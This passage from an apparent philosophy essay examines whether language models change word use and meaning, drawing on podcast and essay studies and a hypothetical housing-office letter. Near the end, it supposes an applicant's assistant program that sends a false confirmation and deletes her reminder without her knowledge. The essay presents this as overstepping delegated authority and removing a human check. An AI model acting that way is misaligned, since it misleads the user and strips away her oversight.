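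In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech because people can't paste words into a conversation, as they can into an abstract, without making them their own. The latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026, that a classifier labelled as unscripted. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release.

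Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44 per cent above this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent, but the rise was statistically credible for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less frequent.

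An experiment with 496 people helps explain how the words spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which called an object by one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

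This is good evidence that people unintentionally pick up words from chatbots, at least for a few minutes. But the experiment used pairs of synonyms, so nobody had to change what they meant by either word. Similarly, a presenter who says "let's delve into the data" means much the same as one who says "let's look closely at the data".

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in about 1.29 million abstracts of scientific papers posted online between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", a word too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using models but had started to remove the words known as signs of ChatGPT. They argue that new models can't be the main cause of the decline, because it would then have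 begun later.

In podcasts, "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then, people had heard about the word's link to ChatGPT and newer models used it less, and either could have caused the fall. The formula in the housing example can't produce a fall below the expected level as long as the machine overuses the word. It assumes that people passively take in a fixed proportion of machine text, but speakers may avoid a word because they associate it with machines.

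The literal meaning of "delve" stayed the same, but readers began to treat the word as a sign that a machine had written the text. This gave people who had always used it a reason to stop. In Grice's terms, the word gained a natural meaning, which word counts alone don't show.

### Do people write more alike?

In the experiment with Indian and American writers, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, also compared the content and style of the essays. They represented each essay as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when people wrote alone and 0.54 when they had suggestions from GPT-4o. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6 per cent of the essays written without suggestions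 and 83.5 per cent of those written with them.

The content changed too. Indian participants who wrote alone about the festival of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and decorating the ground with rangoli patterns. With suggestions, they tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. These descriptions are accurate, and "Diwali" still refers to the same festival, but if they became standard, people who learned about Diwali from them would know less about it.

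On average, the software supplied about half the text of the Indian essays, and two people who accept suggestions from the same program will produce similar texts. These essays therefore don't show that the participants' own habits had changed. To find out whether the similarity outlasts the software, researchers would have to ask the same people to write without it some weeks later, which Agarwal and colleagues didn't do.

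Other research outside the laboratory has begun to look beyond single words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) concerns the rise of antithesis, the pairing of contrasting ideas, in papers on language processing. It also describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports changed in vocabulary and formality and became more positive in tone. Older reports showed several of the same changes when GPT rewrote them.

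Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) go much further in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article that brings together research on language, opinions and reasoning to argue that models are making all three more uniform. For example, when a model polishes people's writing, it becomes harder to infer their politics, personality or age from the text. People who use ChatGPT to generate ideas come up with more of them, but different people's ideas are more alike.

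Sourati and colleagues may well be right about texts that people write with a model. They are less convincing in claiming that models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech". That would be a change in norms, but the studies they cite mostly compare texts or test people in single sessions. They note that nobody has studied the long-term effects on people's thinking. They also accept that some uniformity is useful, because people who express themselves too differently have trouble working together.

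### Has the meaning of any word changed?

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the evidence on a ladder, where changes on the higher rungs matter more for meaning but are harder to detect. The table gives their verdicts, with invented examples from a housing office. Signs of a norm can appear on any rung, so the last row is not a rung of its own.

| Level | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Words | Letters say "complete" more often | Substantial |
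| 2. Phrases and genres | All letters follow the same outline | Emerging |
| 3. Framing and argument | Letters present every delay as the applicant's fault | From experiments, mostly in single sessions |
| 4. Concepts and inferences | "Complete" comes to cover files that nobody has checked | None yet |
| Signs of a norm | Staff correct anyone who uses the word in the old way | Nothing systematic yet |

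The fourth rung and the last row are therefore both empty. This matters because only the fourth rung clearly involves a change in what words apply to. The share of "complete" could rise from 20 to 46 per cent while the word still applied to the same files. Its meaning would change if the model also used "complete" for files with unchecked documents, and staff and applicants came to accept this as correct.

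Liapis and Panagopoulos sensibly treat the word counts as tracers, which show that machine wording enters circulation and stays there. Frequent use might also change a word's meaning by itself. If authors call every finding "crucial", readers may come to take the word as little more than "relevant". Showing that this has happened would require evidence beyond a count of "crucial".

Yakura and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about future models. Some researchers had hoped that fresh human language would protect models from collapse by anchoring them to something outside themselves. Yakura and colleagues say that human language is no longer an independent anchor, because people now talk more like ChatGPT. Human language is indeed no longer wholly independent, but a model would need it to be varied, and a change in the frequency of a few dozen words is very little evidence of how much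 variety human speech has lost.

A study of the word "significant" could help fill the fourth rung. The word has become more frequent since ChatGPT's release. In everyday English it means "important", but in research a result is statistically significant if a test finds that such data would be unlikely without a real effect. Scientists who blur the two meanings can mislead their readers.

Researchers could start by asking several language models to rewrite abstracts from before 2022 and checking whether the models add "significant" to results that no test supports. If the models don't, they have no loose usage to spread. If they do, researchers could then check whether papers published in the past ten years report a suitable test for each result described as significant in the abstract. They could compare fields that adopted language models early with those that adopted them late. If loose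 uses increased equally in both, or started to increase before ChatGPT, the models are probably not the cause.

Even a clear difference might only mean that models had written more of the abstracts, so the researchers would also need to test people working without a model's help. They could randomly give some scientists a writing assistant that uses "significant" loosely and others one that uses it strictly. After a month, all the scientists would read short descriptions of results on their own and say which were significant. The researchers would then tell them what the study had been about. This would resemble the experiment with mugs and cups, but it would test a distinction in meaning rather than just a choice between synonyms.

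Finally, the researchers could look at what referees object to. A referee may tell an author not to call a result significant without a test. If referees in one field stopped making this correction, and scientists there accepted the loose use even when they wrote without a model, the word would have changed its meaning in that field.

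## What would a hybrid account of meaning need?

If "significant" lost its technical sense in some field, language models would have contributed by offering the loose use, scientists by accepting it, and journals by publishing it. A hybrid account of meaning, covering people, language and technology together, may therefore look like the obvious next step. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh attempted a very general one in *Using Words and Things* (2017).

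### What it means for technology to speak

Coeckelbergh rejects three extreme positions. The first is that only humans speak, so words and machines are mute tools whose meaning comes entirely from people. Searle, for instance, holds that paper becomes money because people declare it to be money. The second is that only language speaks and people are merely its medium, a conclusion that some postmodern philosophers drew from Martin Heidegger's later work. The third is that only technology speaks, so artefacts make demands of their own. *Language and technology* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) gives the example of a building that is hard for wheelchair users to enter, although its designer never intended this.

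The same article sorts earlier philosophers by whether they give language and technology an active role in making meaning. Much analytic philosophy gives neither of them this role. Latour and Verbeek gave it to artefacts, but Coeckelbergh thinks that this turn from words to things took it away from language. He wants an account in which humans, language and technology all help make meaning.

In *Using Philosophy of Language in Philosophy of Technology*, Coeckelbergh (2020) connects people, words and things through use. Wittgenstein compared words to the tools in a toolbox, which do different jobs depending on what people are doing. When a builder calls out "Slab!", the word gets its meaning from the work under way. Coeckelbergh argues that tools get their meaning from activities too. People who meet a robot dog already know how to behave with pets, and these habits shape what they do with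 the robot, even if they would never agree that it is a pet. So the robot has a meaning for them before anyone declares what it is. Coeckelbergh thinks of such uses as performances to which all three contribute.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks social meaning starts with a declaration. Clerks probably sorted finished files from unfinished ones long before any procedure defined "complete". But people do the sorting, so the reply shows that meaning can come from habits instead of decisions, but not yet that technology contributes to meaning.

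Fossa (2020), in *Recensione a “Using Words and Things”*, an Italian review of the book, says that the metaphor of speaking is better for rhetoric than for clarity. That seems right. A person who says that a door is locked, a language that has no word for something, and a step that stops a wheelchair all affect people, but only the person has made a claim that could be false.

Fossa's main objection is that Coeckelbergh gives use full authority over meaning without saying whether the use that counts is the majority's, experts' or anyone's. Without an answer, use becomes a black box, and nobody can challenge the meanings it produces. A housing office needs an answer, because its staff and its applicants use "complete" differently.

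Fossa also thinks that Coeckelbergh neglects design. An artefact such as the door often reveals a purpose in a way that a word doesn't, because somebody designed it and most words have no designer. Language models blur this contrast, because the people who built and configured the office's software influenced when the word "complete" appears, even though nobody designed the word itself.

### Meaning without an author

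After ChatGPT's release, Coeckelbergh applied these ideas to language models with David Gunkel, who studies communication. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argue that people who dismiss such models and people who are in awe of them share the assumption that what is really there lies behind the text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT "not particularly innovative" because its underlying techniques were familiar. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, took a chatbot's statements about being sentient as evidence that it was, or nearly was. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel prefer to describe a single process in which the user, the developer, the company and the program all help to produce a text, and they call humans, language and technology its co-authors.

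Coeckelbergh and Gunkel then question whether a text needs an author, a subject they returned to in their book *Communicative AI* (2025). The critic Roland Barthes held that a text's meaning comes together in its reader, and they think this explains how a chatbot's output can mean something without an author. They also draw on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who argued that a sign gets its identity from its differences from other signs. In *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, Gunkel writes that someone who looks up "tree" in a dictionary finds more words, not a tree. He and Coeckelbergh conclude that a model's text needs only other texts, and their contexts, to make sense.

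But relations between words can't be the whole explanation, since they would be the same in the language Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagined, which shares the statistical patterns of English but not its meanings. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say only that people refer to things through interpretation, and don't deny that animals exist. But if a payslip is missing from the file, it stays missing however people interpret the housing office's letter.

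Readers interpret texts differently, so this view invites the objection that any interpretation is acceptable. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answer that communities work out standards of truth and meaning together and keep renewing them. This plausibly explains where standards come from, but it doesn't answer Fossa's question of which standard applies when two groups in the same exchange have different ones.

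### Seven requirements

The following requirements are a synthesis and don't come from any one author. Each responds to a difficulty that has arisen for some theory. An account of meaning that people and machines produce together should:

1. *Say which kind of meaning it explains.* Duranti used a Samoan council's verdict on an orator as evidence about meaning, but the verdict was about responsibility.
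2. *Say what selects one reading on a particular occasion.* Deference to other English speakers gives "bat" its two meanings, but doesn't settle which of them a sentence has.
3. *Give a criterion for what belongs to the system.* An oven depends on a power station that is no part of the baking, so a close connection isn't enough.
4. *Explain error as more than rarity.* If two programs start using a code such as "k7" in a new way, that is only a change until someone has a reason to call it wrong.
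5. *Allow unequal roles.* Latour's man and gun share the shooting, but only the man wants anybody dead.
6. *Say who answers for what is said.* A chatbot in China promised compensation that nobody turned out to owe.
7. *Say what would differ without the machine.* "Complete" might have spread through housing letters anyway, so its rise after an office buys software proves little.

Only an account that claims to cover the whole exchange needs everything on this list. A theory of literal content, for example, has a narrower aim and doesn't need to specify who should apologise.

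### How five accounts compare

The table includes Coeckelbergh's work with Gunkel as part of his account. Its assessment of Cappelen and Dever is based on their theory of the credit-scoring program, not their later claim that ChatGPT has a mind.

| Requirement | Coeckelbergh | Cappelen and Dever | Wee | Esposito | Liapis and Panagopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kind of meaning | Unmet | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
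| 2. Selecting a reading | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| 3. What belongs | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Met | Met |
| 4. Error | Partly met | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met |
| 5. Unequal roles | Partly met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Who answers | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met |
| 7. Without the machine | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |

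A hybrid account would need to specify which kind of meaning it explains. Cappelen and Dever explain content that can be true or false. Liapis and Panagopoulos explain shared patterns of use, and say they aren't asking what meanings are. Wee uses hearers' willingness to anthropomorphise to explain what they think somebody meant, but he doesn't separate this from what the words mean. Esposito defines communication carefully but uses "understanding" in two senses. Coeckelbergh applies "meaning" to words, to robots, and to the stories people use to make sense of their lives, which is too much for one theory to explain.

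A hybrid account needs a way to select one reading over others. Wee gives the clearest answer, which is that the hearer selects the reading, but he then can't explain error, such as a driver misreading a car park sign. Coeckelbergh's appeal to activities narrows the choice, because "Slab!" on a building site is unlikely to be a remark about geology, but it doesn't settle the reading when two groups use a word differently. Cappelen and Dever's training examples tie the program's output to credit risk, but their proposal about names would pick out the wrong Muhammad. Esposito counts misunderstandings as communication, so she doesn't choose between readings. Liapis and Panagopoulos study which wordings spread, regardless of what each use of them means.

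A hybrid account would need to say what belongs to the system it describes. Esposito follows Luhmann in holding that society consists of communications and that minds are outside it. For Liapis and Panagopoulos, something belongs if it helps to generate, select, take up or keep wordings in a particular practice. This rules out the power station, and seems to rule out the office's checklist too, since the checklist decides what counts as complete but may never affect how often anyone uses the word. The system that spreads a word therefore differs from the one that fixes what it applies to. Cappelen and Dever identify the examples that give an output its content, but also rely on users' purposes without saying which users. Wee's assemblages can always take in new members. Fossa's summary of Coeckelbergh lists culture, power, stories and human bodies among the things that shape use, which seems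 to exclude nothing.

A hybrid account would need to explain error. Cappelen and Dever can say that the program is wrong about Lucie even if it has matched every mark the coders made. Liapis and Panagopoulos look for correction, but a correction may concern only style. Coeckelbergh's account has rules and shared standards, and lacks only a way to decide whose they are.

*Roles and responsibility.* Most of the accounts allow people and machines to do different jobs. Coeckelbergh (2020) also did this in *When Machines Talk*, writing that "Only humans can make sense of the world", but he and Gunkel say little in their paper about how the contributions of human and machine co-authors differ. No account fully explains who is responsible for a message. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe responsibility as responding to others, which explains to whom someone is responsible but not who is responsible.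 Wee follows Goffman in dividing responsibility among several roles but gives no rule for what each role owes the hearer. Liapis and Panagopoulos want schools, courts and other institutions with long-lived templates to ask where a wording came from before adopting it. This is sensible advice about language in general, but it doesn't identify whom an applicant should contact about a particular letter.

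A hybrid account of meaning would need to explain what difference the machine makes. Liapis and Panagopoulos compare the language people use with an estimate of what they would have used otherwise. Esposito, and Cappelen and Dever, point to answers or categories that nobody had before the machine produced them, though this doesn't show that people would never have found them without it. Wee's theory does predict that replacing the machine with a person would change little unless hearers then treated the speaker as more human. On Coeckelbergh's view, language and technology make any experience of meaning possible, so we can't compare it with a situation without technology. We can still compare one technology with another, such as a language model with a printed form.

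### The housing office's letter

Take the letter that the clerk released after a glance, and suppose the payslip was never on file. Suppose also that the application form ends with a list of required documents and the sentence, "We will assess your application once it is complete."

The letter's literal content, that every required document is on file, is false. The letter also commits the office, but it has speaker meaning only if the clerk understood the sentence, and it has little effect on the shared pattern of use.

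According to the form, assessment comes *after* the application is complete. This is evidence against reading "complete" to mean that the whole process is over, as an applicant might. A competent reader of the form can work this out without seeing the office's internal checklist. If the form hadn't mentioned completeness, there would have been grounds for both the everyday reading and the office's, and perhaps neither would have been the correct one.

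What belongs to the system depends on the kind of meaning. One test for literal content is to change one thing, keep the letter and the files as they are, and see whether different files count as complete. By this test the checklist belongs to the system, because adding a document to it changes which files are complete. The language model and the electricity supply don't belong, because changing them only affects which sentence the office sends.

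The model contributes more to the content of a sentence when a word is ambiguous. Suppose it wrote "We have found your case" to an applicant who had left a suitcase at the office. Like "racket", "case" is two words. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the model's internal processing settles which of them it has used, so the model would help to fix the content of that sentence.

The test for commitment is different: whether a change would alter who has to stand by the letter. Changing the manager's decision to send letters in the office's name would do this, but changing the checklist would not. So no single collection of people and things counts as "the system" behind the letter.

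The letter's error doesn't depend on such letters being rare. Suppose that 70 of every 100 letters saying "complete" concerned files with something missing. Those letters would still be false, because staff who opened the files would withdraw the letters and apologise. "Complete" would start to change its meaning if staff stopped treating such letters as mistakes.

The participants differ in what they can do about the mistake. A manager can change the checklist. The clerk can hold a letter back but can't decide that payslips no longer matter. The applicant can complain, and the software can generate a different sentence. Calling them all co-authors obscures which of them could have corrected the mistake.

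The office is responsible to the applicant for the letter because it sent the letter in its own name and can correct the record. If she stopped looking for her payslip because of the letter, honouring it might mean giving her more time and keeping her place in the queue. The office can argue with the clerk or the software company later, without making her wait for the result.

How much the machine contributed depends on what would have been used instead. If clerks had opened each file and then sent a printed card reading "Your application is complete," the card would have had the same content and created the same commitment, but the clerk would have looked for the payslip. If clerks had written every letter by hand, they would normally also have meant what they wrote. For a single letter, the machine made the mistake more likely without changing what the sentence meant.

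### Three variations

Small changes to the case affect some of these verdicts and leave others alone.

| | As described above | The clerk has his own definition | Nobody at the office reads the draft | The applicant's software replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal content | False | False | False | False |
| Speaker meaning | The clerk's, if he took the sentence in | The clerk's, and possibly true | Only the office's general intention to inform | As described above |
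| Who answers for the letter | The office | The office | The office | The office |
| Who answers for the reply | No reply | No reply | No reply | The applicant, if she authorised it |
| Who could have noticed the mistake | The clerk and the applicant | The applicant | The applicant | The clerk |

Suppose first that the clerk reads the draft carefully but thinks an application is complete once the applicant has filled in every box on the form. This applicant has, so he agrees with the sentence and sends it. If he would accept a colleague's correction, he resembles Burge's patient. He used "complete" as the office uses it, but had a false belief about which files it covers. If he would insist on his own definition, he meant something true by a false sentence.

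The applicant's letter is false either way, and the applicant can't see what the clerk had in mind. The case would be less clear if every clerk shared his definition and nobody consulted the checklist any more, because the office's standard might then have changed without anyone deciding to change it.

Now suppose the software sends its drafts directly. The office still has a general intention to tell applicants how their files stand, but nobody means that this file is complete. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the letter has no content. Gunkel would find its meaning in the applicant's reading, as he finds any text's meaning in its reader's. The checklist still makes the sentence false, as it did when a clerk was involved. But there is no clerk to ask about the missing payslip, so the office has to ask instead why a manager thought it safe to send letters that nobody had checked.

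In the last case, the clerk is back, but the applicant now has an assistant program that handles her official post. It receives the letter, replies "Thank you. I confirm that all my documents are up to date", and deletes her reminder to look for the payslip. She reads neither the letter nor the reply.

This is awkward for theories that start from the recipient. Gunkel would have to count the program as a reader, or say that the letter means nothing until somebody opens it. Wee needs a hearer who treats the sender as more or less human, and Esposito needs a participant who thinks. Yet the program deleted the reminder because the letter wrongly reported that the application was complete. This is easier to explain if the letter already had its content when it arrived.

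There are now two false statements. The office answers for the letter. If the applicant authorised the program to make declarations for her, she answers for the reply, although she didn't know it existed. If she authorised it only to sort her post, she has good reason to disown the reply, and the office may have good reason to say it couldn't have known.

The reply also removed a safeguard by taking the applicant out of the exchange. She knew that she had never found the payslip, but neither program had this information. If she had read the letter, she might have wondered how her application could be complete. Without her, catching the mistake depended on a clerk who had forty letters to release.

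### Do we need a hybrid account at all?

Stone and Stojnić hold that existing theories of human language already cover machine-written text. The example of the letter supports this view. Convention and the office's rules explained its content, Grice's analysis covered the clerk, and familiar ideas about organisations settled who had to answer for it. None of these ideas was developed for language models, and adding that a hybrid system produced the letter would not have changed any of the conclusions. Since none of the five accounts compared meets every requirement, it may be better to use several theories, each for the kind of meaning it explains well.

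Liapis and Panagopoulos answer part of this by suggesting that Putnam's division of linguistic labour has gained a non-human participant, whose contributions derive statistically from that same division of labour. People still judge which wordings are acceptable, but earlier machine text may have influenced their standards. If this is correct, the old theories still apply, but to a changed community. An externalist can accept that without revising the theory, because externalism doesn't restrict where a community's habits come from.

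A hybrid account is more likely to work where the different kinds of meaning affect one another. Suppose the housing office decides to honour its false letters because applicants have relied on them. Checking for payslips then makes little difference to applications, so clerks stop checking. New clerks learn that a file is complete once the letter has gone out, and they correct colleagues who say otherwise. The office's commitments have changed what "complete" applies to.

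A theory of content takes the office's standard as given, and a theory of commitment takes the content of the letter as given, so neither can describe this sequence on its own. Defenders of the existing theories can say that it is enough to apply them in turn, as a historian of any word would. They are probably right that no step requires a new idea of what meaning is. But this leaves open how each step led to the next, and whether the same thing would have happened with printed cards. A hybrid account could answer these questions without redefining meaning.
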